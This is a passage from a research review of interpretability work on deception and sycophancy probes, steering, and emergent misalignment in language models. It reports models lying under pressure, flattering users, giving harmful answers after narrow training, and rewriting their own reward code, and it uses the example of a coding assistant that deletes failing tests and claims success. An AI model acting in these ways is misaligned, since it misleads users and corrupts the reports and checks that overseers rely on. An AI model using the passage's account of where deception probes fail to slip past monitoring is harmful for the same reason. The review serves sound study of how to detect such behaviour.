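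### Sixteen types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether one such probe could detect the many things people call deception. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, evasion, forgery and concealment, and trained a separate probe on each pair. Most of their experiments used Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from Google.

For each type, they also generated a set of honest and deceptive responses, worded differently from the training instructions. The matched probe ranked in the top three for its own type in 8 of 16 cases. Random ranking would put it there in about 3, so the match helped. But many other probes also did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests these probes detected something those types share.

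The probes fell into a few groups based on their scores on a wider collection of responses. Six probes, including those for white lies, evasion and forgery, gave very similar scores, with correlations of about 0.85, so some everyday distinctions between kinds of deceit may make little difference inside this model. The counterfeiting probe did not group with any other. Seven control probes for harmless behaviour, such as joking and role-play, formed their own group, which is some evidence that the deception probes were detecting more than pretence.

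Natarajan and colleagues then tried the probes on ten existing datasets of the model's own replies. The probe from the original instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen using separate data, had 0.721. Choosing the best deception-type probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the probes were chosen using the same results they were scored on, so their lead is partly luck. To check how much was luck, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

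The original probe did worst on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they seem to believe. Its AUROC was 0.374, which means that when an honest reply was paired with a deceptive one, it usually scored the honest reply as more deceptive. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and answers truthfully about software problems in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may respond to a mismatch between the answer and the role, since a loyal spokesperson might be expected to lie.

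They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, subjects, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the subject of the training sentences explained 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the lie is about. The result shows that the subject matters little, but it doesn't show that the probes detect an intention to deceive. A probe that detected only what kind of instruction the model had received would also depend heavily on the instructions.

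### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Engineers mostly want to detect lies that a model tells without being instructed to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared these with instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt gave the model a scenario, a fact and a question about that fact. Some prompts also told it to be honest or to deceive. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it had.

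| Training examples | Test examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

Transfer was good in both directions but better from spontaneous to instructed deception. One likely reason is that a probe can separate instructed lies perfectly by detecting the instruction, so training doesn't push it to use other features. A probe trained on spontaneous lies can't use this shortcut, and the features it does use seem to be present in instructed lies too. Luikham also suggests that the judge's imperfect labels may have made the probe less likely to rely on quirks of the spontaneous data.

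Transfer was much worse when probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified 99.5% of honest replies in the spontaneous set, but only 39% of omissions and 16% of fabrications. A probe trained on spontaneous examples did far better on the instructed set, correctly identifying at least 92% of each class. The broad distinction between deception and honesty was therefore projectible from instructed to spontaneous cases, but learning the instructed types of deception was little help in identifying the spontaneous ones.

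Luikham also measured the cosine of the angle between the two deception directions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the directions overlap but are far from identical. The overlap might come from deception itself or from other features that the two sets of scenarios share. The results come from one model, and another language model, GPT-5 mini, wrote the scenarios.

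### Failed transfer and quirks of the training data

Probes don't always transfer this well. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) covers three forms of deception: false answers given on instruction, lies told while playing a role, and answers on the MASK benchmark that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. The table shows the AUROC for the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest of four Gemma 3 models.

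| Training examples | Instructed answers | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was almost perfect on its own form and mostly poor on the others. A probe that had picked up nothing relevant would score about 0.5, but the probe that scored 0.15 ranked the honest MASK answer as more deceptive in 85% of pairs. It must have used some feature that goes with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other. That feature could be tone or length, if the lies were short and plain in one dataset and long and elaborate in the other.

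Kumar found that ordinary probes for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to chance when the model wrote like a pirate, poet or robot. After Kumar added four such styles to the training data, the new probes averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on four styles they had not seen, including slang and sarcasm. The activations contained better information, but the original probes had missed it because their training data were too uniform.

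But it is unclear whether that information was about deception. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers in Kumar's first dataset were correct, because the model had not followed the instruction to lie. The probes scored these just as highly as real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. They might have detected an intention to lie that the model failed to carry out, or just the instruction to lie in the prompt. Training on more styles doesn't separate these possibilities, because the prompts still tell the model to lie whatever the style of the reply.

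Kumar also rejects the idea that deception has a single direction, partly because the direction along which activations vary most gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This argument is weak because that direction might reflect something else, such as topic, and because every linear probe, including Kumar's near-perfect ones, scores responses along a single direction. The poor transfer between datasets is better evidence against a universal direction, but it is not conclusive either.

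*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) explains why a probe trained on one kind of lie can fail on another. Suppose one feature is active in all of a model's lies, a second only in lies about science, and a third only in lies about history. A probe trained on science lies might put all its weight on the second feature. It would then fail on history lies, even though the first feature would have worked for both.

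Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical claims. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. The researchers take this to show that there was a general direction that training on one form at a time had missed.

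But joint training can also succeed by combining narrower features. In the example of science and history, a probe that put equal weight on the second and third features would catch both kinds of lie but miss lies about sport. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may be combinations of this kind. A stricter test would train a probe on every form except one and then try it on the form left out.

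Successful transfer doesn't rule out narrower signals either, because a model can have general and specific signals of truth at once. After Ying and colleagues removed the most general directions from the activations, they could still train accurate probes for individual kinds of statement, but these probes performed near chance on the other kinds.

A model's training also affects how much sycophantic lies differ from other falsehoods. Probes for four of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before Llama-3.3-70B's developers trained it to act as an assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. A finding about transfer in one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

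In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to remove quirks of the training data directly. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into *principal components*, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. With only a few well-chosen components, a probe trained on one dataset did nearly as well on a second dataset as a probe trained on that second dataset. The directions that ordinary probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training data, while the directions that transferred seemed more abstract.

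To choose components without knowing in advance which would work, they had a language model compare the highest- and lowest-scoring examples for each one and judge whether the contrast looked like a general form of deception. For reports about insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best choice of components, but for deliberate underperformance it closed only 25%. If an ordinary probe scored 0.60 and the best choice 0.90 in both cases, for example, this method would score about 0.83 for insider trading and 0.68 for underperformance.

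### A claimed signal across models and languages

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) makes the strongest claim of successful transfer, reporting a "partly universal linear geometry of deception across model families, lie formats, and human languages". Its experiments on transfer between model families used three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B) with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

Researchers can't normally apply one model's probe to another, because the activations differ in number and meaning. Nyoma solved this by giving all three models the same 48 neutral prompts and converting each new list of activations into 48 numbers, its cosine similarities with the activations for each neutral prompt. Houses in two cities with unrelated street plans could be compared in a similar way, by listing each house's distance from the station, the cathedral and other landmarks found in both cities.

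Probes trained on one family and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.933. When the form of the lie also changed, from role-play to a bluffing game or the reverse, the average fell to 0.821. Within Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on English lies about capital cities scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so a probe might have detected only length. Nyoma added meaningless filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The AUROC across languages stayed at 1.000, and transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. But transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed; the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma treats the Phi-3 result as unresolved because the filler affected that model unusually strongly.

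This control matched prompt length but not reply length. It also introduced a new difference, since only the honest prompts contained filler. A probe trained on such prompts in English could learn to detect the absence of filler, and would then score perfectly in Russian without detecting deception. Adding filler to both kinds of prompt, while still matching their lengths, would remove this problem.

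Switching from role-play to bluffing is a better control because it changes the wording of the request. But both are games in which the prompt asks for something false, so a probe that detects the game or the request for a falsehood, rather than deception, might still transfer between them. Nyoma could test this with a role-play in which the character tells the truth.

A separate experiment in *Rift* controlled for another confusion, between lying and being wrong. Nyoma trained one version of GPT-2, a small early language model, to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and another version always to give the wrong answers. Only the first had learned the truth as well as the lie. Nyoma compared how complicated their activations were, using a measure called *residual rank*:

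residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ's are the strengths, in descending order, of the independent patterns in a table of activations with one row per token. Residual rank is high if the eight strongest patterns leave much of the table unexplained. It was 0.165 for the model that lied when triggered and 0.077 for the one that had learned only wrong answers, so being wrong can't alone explain the difference.

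The trigger might explain the higher residual rank because it makes the prompt longer. A table with 12 rows has at most 12 patterns, and if they were equally strong, the residual rank would be 1 − 8/12, or 0.33. With 16 rows, it would be 0.5. In Nyoma's later experiment with matched prompt lengths, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, all 20 lies still had a higher residual rank. That makes length a less likely explanation, though the filler again appeared only in the honest prompts.

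### Transfer between deception and sycophancy

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested how well linear probes transfer within and between deception and sycophancy. They used five datasets for each, with Llama 3.2 3B as the main model and Llama 3 8B for comparison. The deception datasets included role-play and instructed lies. Three of the sycophancy datasets came from ELEPHANT's tests of validation, hedging and framing.

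Ordinary probes for sycophancy fell into two clusters, transferring well between datasets within a cluster but poorly across clusters. The deception datasets showed no clear clusters. The sycophancy clusters fit the suspicion that "sycophancy" covers at least two behaviours that need separate study, but they might also reflect similar questions and formats in some datasets.

The sycophancy test sets were also small, at 22 to 40 examples each. With 11 sycophantic and 11 non-sycophantic responses, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.1. The general pattern of clusters could hold despite errors of that size, but small differences between pairs of datasets are weak evidence.

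Mahadik and Skapars then looked for a more general signal. They had the model answer questions as various characters, such as a flatterer, a yes-man, a sceptic and a blunt adviser, and averaged its activations for each. The main difference between these averages separated the sycophantic characters from the others. In a similar set for deception, the main difference separated characters such as a spin doctor from others such as a whistleblower.

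Training probes on only the three directions along which the characters varied most, rather than on all the activations, improved transfer between the two sycophancy clusters and between most deception datasets. Using directions built from both deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer between the two behaviours. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had done worst, while some probes got slightly worse on the datasets they were trained on. We would expect this if the restriction removed patterns that were useful only on those datasets.

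The shared directions are harder to interpret. Flatterers and spin doctors both mislead people, but both also tend to sound positive, while whistleblowers and blunt advisers bring bad news. A probe that detected an upbeat tone might therefore transfer from one behaviour to the other. Adding cheerful characters who tell the truth and gloomy ones who lie would help separate tone from honesty. Both models are much smaller than the ones most people use, so the clusters may not appear in larger models.

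### Deciding which outputs are deceptive

All these results depend on correctly labelled responses. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the clear examples they need. They want a detector that identifies strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a response as strategic, a researcher has to know something about the model's beliefs and goals.

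Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no aim of misleading her. To tell a reflex from an attempt to mislead, a researcher can change what the victim knows and see whether the behaviour changes, as Shkolnikov did with the stock trader's manager. The labels in most datasets don't come from such a test.

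A second difficulty is role-play. One prompt in the MASK benchmark asks the model to play a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own ramrod posture and then assured the President that the documents were safe. MASK classifies this as dishonest, but an actor who says the same line on stage deceives nobody. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. This doesn't prove that the model suspected this while playing the agent, since the question may have prompted the suspicion.

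Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had accepted the claim, its false statements about its identity were honest mistakes. The same doubt applies to the sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues studied. A model that changes its answer because the user claims a doctorate in mathematics may be flattering the user, or may have taken the doctorate as evidence that the user is right. In the second case, a probe for lies should give the model's answer a low score.

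In Ying and colleagues' data, a probe's transfer score can depend heavily on how lies are labeled. In one dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and they counted true statements as lies because the user would expect false ones. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Counting the false statements as lies instead would have reversed the probe's direction and raised its AUROC to about 0.72.

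Bad labels can make the worse of two detectors look better. Suppose a researcher labels responses as deceptive whenever the model was instructed to lie, but 30% of those responses are honest because the model didn't follow the instruction. A perfect detector of deception would rank the other 70% correctly but would do no better than chance at separating the mislabelled responses from those labelled honest. Its AUROC would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, while a probe that detected only the instruction would score 1.

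Smith and colleagues considered several solutions to these problems. Researchers could look for statements that a model knows to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still need to know what it believes and whether it is playing a role. They could also rely on cases where the model writes out a plan to deceive before answering. These cases are usually clear, but a probe trained on them might detect only deception that the model puts into words. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying models that use tools, because a model's actions may contradict what it says. For example, a coding assistant that deletes failing tests and immediately reports that all tests passed gives better evidence of deception than a chatbot that gives two different answers.

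Even with perfect labels, a general detector might not be possible. Interrogators can sometimes catch human liars because many people feel stress when they lie, but a model's lies might have no such common effect. Smith and colleagues compare this possibility to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no internal feature for them because it finds each one through a new search of possible moves. Deception in a model could be projectible in the same way, so that people could predict when it will occur even if it has no common signal for a probe to detect.

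## Interventions and whether changing one form of a behaviour changes the others

A probe can detect a signal that accompanies deception without helping to produce it, much as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. To find out what produces a behaviour, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes too.

The same method can test whether two behaviours belong together. If one mechanism makes a chatbot both flatter users and accept their wrong answers, weakening that mechanism should reduce both. If a researcher can reduce the flattery but the model accepts wrong answers as often as before, at least one of the behaviours depends on something that the other doesn't need. The two may still share most of their causes, as with double dissociations in patients. A drop in both behaviours doesn't by itself show that they have a common source,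 because a model damaged so badly that it writes gibberish will also stop flattering users and accepting their wrong answers.

### Steering with a difference in means

Researchers often intervene by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. A researcher collects replies that show the behaviour and replies that don't, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

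w = (average activations with the behaviour) − (average activations without it)

This is the *difference in means*. To steer, she adds a multiple of w to the activations h at that layer:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α should make the behaviour more common, and a negative α should make it rarer. Suppose a model has only two activations. The first averages 3 in flattering replies and 1 in other replies, while the second averages 1 in both. The difference in means is (2, 0), so with α = 0.5 the researcher adds 1 to the first activation and leaves the second unchanged.

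Like a probe, a difference in means can also pick up quirks of the examples, such as the length of the replies.

### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare three behaviours. In its main example, a user says what he thinks 18 − 12 is and asks the model for its view.

- In *sycophantic agreement*, the user says 5 and the model also answers 5.
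- In *genuine agreement*, the user says 6 and the model answers 6.
- In *sycophantic praise*, the model calls the user brilliant, whatever answer it gives.

A model that replies "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" therefore shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

To exclude models that were merely bad at subtraction, the researchers kept a question only if the model, when asked neutrally, answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts and assigned the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any other. They had users introduce themselves as professors so that calling them brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would be clearly excessive praise. They built nine datasets this way, covering arithmetic, city locations, Spanish vocabulary and other simple facts.

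They then computed a direction for each behaviour at every layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. In layers 2 to 10, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of about 0.07, although this rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

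The table shows what happened when the researchers steered three models along each direction. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
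| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

In every row, the steered behaviour changed far more than the others. The difference was smaller when praise was steered in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where another behaviour changed a fifth as much as praise did. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviours have separate internal representations and that reducing one kind of sycophancy need not reduce another.

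### One dial or two signals

The evidence for separating the two kinds of agreement is weaker than it looks in the table, because both started at a limit. Half of the users' claims were true. Before steering, the model agreed with essentially all of the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so genuine agreement could hardly rise and sycophantic agreement could hardly fall. The researchers then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down.

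Suppose the model had a single dial for agreeing with the user, and at its current setting it agreed with every true claim and no false ones. Turning the dial up would increase only agreement with false claims, and turning it down would reduce only agreement with true ones. Each intervention would seem to affect a separate kind of agreement, even though both turned the same dial.

A single dial would not explain why the two directions become nearly perpendicular in later layers, but two general signals would. Suppose the later layers represent only whether a reply agrees with the user and whether it is true, using 1 for yes and −1 for no. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, −1) and genuine agreement is (1, 1). The two kinds of disagreement are (−1, 1) when the model is right and (−1, −1) when it is wrong. If all four are equally common, comparing each kind of agreement with everything else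 gives these differences in means:

sycophantic agreement: (1, −1) − (−1/3, 1/3) = (4/3, −4/3)

genuine agreement: (1, 1) − (−1/3, −1/3) = (4/3, 4/3)

These directions are exactly perpendicular. In early layers, before the model represents which answer is true, the second number would be 0 for every reply and the two directions would be identical. The fall in similarity from 0.99 to 0.07 could therefore come from one agreement signal present throughout the model and a truth signal that appears partway through, without any mechanism specific to sycophantic agreement.

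The researchers could test this explanation by comparing right and wrong disagreements. If these differ along the same line as genuine and sycophantic agreement, a general truth signal may be enough to explain both differences. If they don't, the model probably represents something specific to agreeing with a false claim.

The separation of praise from agreement is more convincing, because neither explanation applies to it. But the researchers added the praise to the replies themselves, independently of whether the reply agreed with the user. They also measured the rate of praise artificially, by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and a classifier judge the adjective. The results show that a model can produce complimentary words without agreeing more, but they are weaker evidence on whether the same thing prompts a model to compliment users and to accept their mistakes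 in ordinary conversations.

A follow-up by Vennemeyer et al., *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), separates praise from agreement but groups it with the subtler validation that ELEPHANT measures. It treats praise and validation as the same tendency to affirm users, differing mainly in how explicit they are. That is a claim about a common cause, which a researcher could test by steering a model along the praise direction and checking whether its ELEPHANT scores change.

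### Harder questions and weaker effects

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried questions that invite misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport. Qwen3-30B agreed with a user's false claim in 49.8% of replies and with a true one in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with false claims by 4.5 percentage points and with true claims by 0.2. Steering towards genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and with false claims by 0.9.

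These effects are small, even though the researchers steered eight times as strongly as in the controlled experiments. But the comparison is a better test of the single dial, because both rates had room to change. A single dial would not easily explain why one direction mainly affected agreement with false claims and another mainly affected agreement with true ones, but a combination of agreement and truth signals could.

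Results were more mixed on SYCON-Bench, in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering along the genuine-agreement direction. But both interventions increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 per conversation.

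Sycophancy on hard questions may also involve a different process from sycophancy on easy ones. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions along with a user's wrong opinion, and the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. For one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, they also estimated which answer it would give if it stopped at each layer. The model developed a preference for the right answer in the later layers when no opinion was given, but with the opinion that preference never became strong, and the model began to favour the user's answer at around layer 19. It therefore did not seem to reach the right answer and then suppress it. A direction that Vennemeyer and colleagues found using subtraction, where the model is almost certain of the answer, may not capture the process on harder questions.

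### Coarse directions

Earlier researchers reduced sycophancy by steering along a single "sycophancy" direction, which can work even if sycophancy is several behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour. For example, the average of two perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each. Steering along that average will change both behaviours, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

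A direction that reduces sycophancy need not come from examples of sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduced sycophancy about as well as directions that researchers had built for that purpose. A successful steering experiment is therefore poor evidence that the direction's label refers to a single mechanism.

Steering along a coarse direction can also reduce behaviour that people want to keep. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, told Llama-3-8B to talk like a friend and tested whether it agreed with each side of a topic. The model tended to agree both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On topics like this it agreed with 93.2% of statements on average. Steering along the difference between disagreement and agreement cut that rate by 88.9%, but it also cut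 agreement with correct facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14.3%. With a neutral prompt and half the steering strength, agreement with correct facts fell from 100% to 70%.

Buchan takes the gap between 88.9% and 14.3% as evidence that the two kinds of agreement respond differently to steering, since both were common to begin with. But two agreement rates can both be near 100% even when the model favours one answer much more strongly than the other. Suppose its log-odds of agreeing are 3 about cats and 8 about the Earth, which give agreement rates of 95% and 99.97%. If steering subtracts 5 from both, the rates fall to 12% and 95%, so the same change in log-odds almost eliminates one kind of agreement and barely affects the other. Buchan accepts that the topics most open to steering may be those where the model's agreement is shallow.

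Separate analysis of the activations gave better evidence that the two kinds of agreement differ. They occupied largely different regions, although the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Buchan concludes that researchers may be able to detect a distinction in a model's activations without being able to act on it by this method. More precise interventions might still work, and the main results come from one small model.

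### Three proposed modes of sycophancy

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose three modes of sycophancy, divided by apparent motive: agreeing to keep a relationship warm, flattering to win approval, and yielding to avoid conflict. They wrote a system prompt, or set of standing instructions, for a character of each type and for a neutral one, then gave Gemma 2 9B the same 948 situations with each prompt. In one situation, a manager asks the model to approve a misleading quarterly report.

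The replies were hard to tell apart. Another language model, given these replies and some from an anti-sycophancy character, correctly identified which of the five characters had written each one 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding replies and usually mistook them for warm ones. By contrast, linear probes on the activations separated the modes and the neutral condition perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

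The gap between 57.8% and 100% is less informative than it looks. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For each situation, the prompts differed only in how they described the character. A probe could therefore get a perfect score just by detecting which of four fixed descriptions the model had read. The language model that judged the replies did not see those descriptions and, unlike the probes, was not trained on labelled examples.

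To address this problem, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 further situations without character descriptions. A new probe at layer 18 distinguished the three modes in these situations with 96.7% accuracy. But the warm situations involved someone vulnerable, the approval-seeking ones offered a reward such as a promotion, and the conflict-avoiding ones involved an angry person. The probe might therefore have detected the kind of situation in the input rather than how the model was going to respond.

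A better test is whether a probe trained on the character descriptions works on the new situations. At layer 18, the probe was right 35% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. After the researchers corrected for the overall shift that character descriptions cause, accuracy rose to 58.3% at that layer and 81.7% at layer 22, the best of the six layers they tried. This is evidence that the two sets have something in common, though it may only be a topic, since a character who fears a backlash and a situation with an angry colleague both involve conflict.

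The study's interventions give little evidence that the three modes have separate mechanisms. Removing a mode's main directions caused less than 7% as much disruption as removing the whole layer's output. All three modes also moved the activations in one common direction, which accounted for about 40% of the variation in their differences from the neutral condition. Of 96 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the others, but none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their modes may reflect patterns in the text of the situations, and that they have not yet tried to steer the model from one mode to another.

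To separate mechanisms from inputs, a researcher can compare what the model does in similar conversations. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) came closer to this in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, using conversations in which a user objected after the model had corrected a false claim or declined to share an opinion. They computed one direction from the factual conversations by comparing replies in which the model gave way with replies in which it held firm. They computed a second direction in the same way from the opinion conversations. Because each comparison stayed within one type of conversation, a difference between facts and opinions could not by itself create either direction.

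The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B, and steering along either one changed both forms of sycophancy by similar amounts. In LLaMA-3.1-8B the similarity was −0.11. Steering along each form's own direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 59, while steering along the other form's direction changed them by 11 and 19. The distinction between facts and opinions therefore mattered much more in LLaMA than in Gemma, though even in LLaMA changing one form usually changed the other somewhat.

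### Narrow training and emergent misalignment

Steering lasts only while a researcher applies it, and she chooses where to apply it. Training uses an automatic procedure to change the model's weights in whatever ways improve its performance on the training examples. Those changes can also affect behaviour that is not in the examples.

The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on insecure computer code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humans. Other researchers have since produced similar effects by training models on bad advice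 and by rewarding them for exploiting loopholes.

The size of the effect is hard to compare between studies. Many researchers use fewer than about fifty questions and have a language model judge the answers, so the result depends on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer harmful. Poor training can also make a model less capable, and its confused answers may look malicious.

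Domingues and colleagues therefore trained eight models on 13 datasets and tested each on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with harmless answers. The comparison models hardly changed, so the spread was due to the harmful content of the answers and not just to further training on those subjects.

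Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had increased. An engineer who knows only that training has made a model "misaligned" therefore can't tell whether it has become more sycophantic, more deceptive or both. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

### Explanations of the spread

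Several researchers attribute emergent misalignment to a *persona*, a general pattern of behaviour that the model learned from its original training text. On this view, a model can most easily get better at writing insecure code by acting more like a malicious character, who would also give bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes how researchers have looked for such personas by comparing a model's activations under instructions that describe an evil character with its activations under instructions that describe a kind one. The difference between the two defines a direction, and narrow training on harmful examples moved models along it.

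Betley and colleagues emphasise the intent implied by the training examples. When users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, the trained model did not give harmful answers elsewhere. This result also fits the persona explanation, because a teacher who supplies insecure code on request is not malicious.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* instead explores whether the spread follows from similarities in how the original model represents different prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that fits this idea. A model's activations on test prompts before the narrow training helped predict how well it would behave on them afterwards. Training also shifted activations on the training and test prompts in similar ways. If similarity matters, researchers might use it to predict which behaviours a set of examples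 will change, including behaviours that no everyday category groups together.

These explanations are compatible, since prompts that evoke the same persona may also have similar representations. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another under the same conditions.

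### Training for warmth

The spread can also start with harmless examples. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), by Ibrahim and colleagues, reports that training for warmth also made models more sycophantic. The instructions for producing the warmer replies called for caring language, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. They also required every factual detail to stay the same, so the training examples were not meant to teach models to accept false claims.

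How surprising this is depends on the measure of sycophancy. ELEPHANT already counts validating the user's feelings as sycophancy, so a higher score there would be a direct result of the training. If the models also accepted more false claims, the change would have spread from one behaviour to another, and the drop in reliability suggests that something like this happened. Such a spread would also fit the dilemma Pulipaka and colleagues noticed, in which the same models tended to be either compliant or cold.

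In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misconduct, starting with echoing users' political views. In a small share of trials, the models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward, although none of the training tasks had involved this. Retraining them to behave well on the early tasks made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The models are old by now, but the last result is a reason not to assume that removing the first behaviour in such a series will remove all the behaviours that followed from it.

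### Separate controls with a common cause

Vennemeyer and colleagues could change a model's praise with little effect on its agreement, yet training for warmth seems to have changed both the tone of a model's replies and its willingness to agree. These findings are compatible because behaviours that can be changed separately may still share a cause. Someone who tested only interventions that target a single behaviour might wrongly conclude that the behaviours are unrelated.

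A simple model shows how this could happen in training. Let u be a tendency to please the user, which affects both behaviours, and let a and p be influences specific to agreement and to praise:

agreement = u + a

praise = u + p

A researcher who steers along p raises praise without changing agreement. Suppose an engineer instead trains the model on replies with more praise. The standard training method changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on the target. Since u and p affect praise equally, a small step might add 1 to each. Praise then rises by 2 and agreement by 1, although none of the examples involved agreement. If the engineer also includes examples in which the model praises users but corrects their mistakes, training can lower a to offset the rise in agreement.

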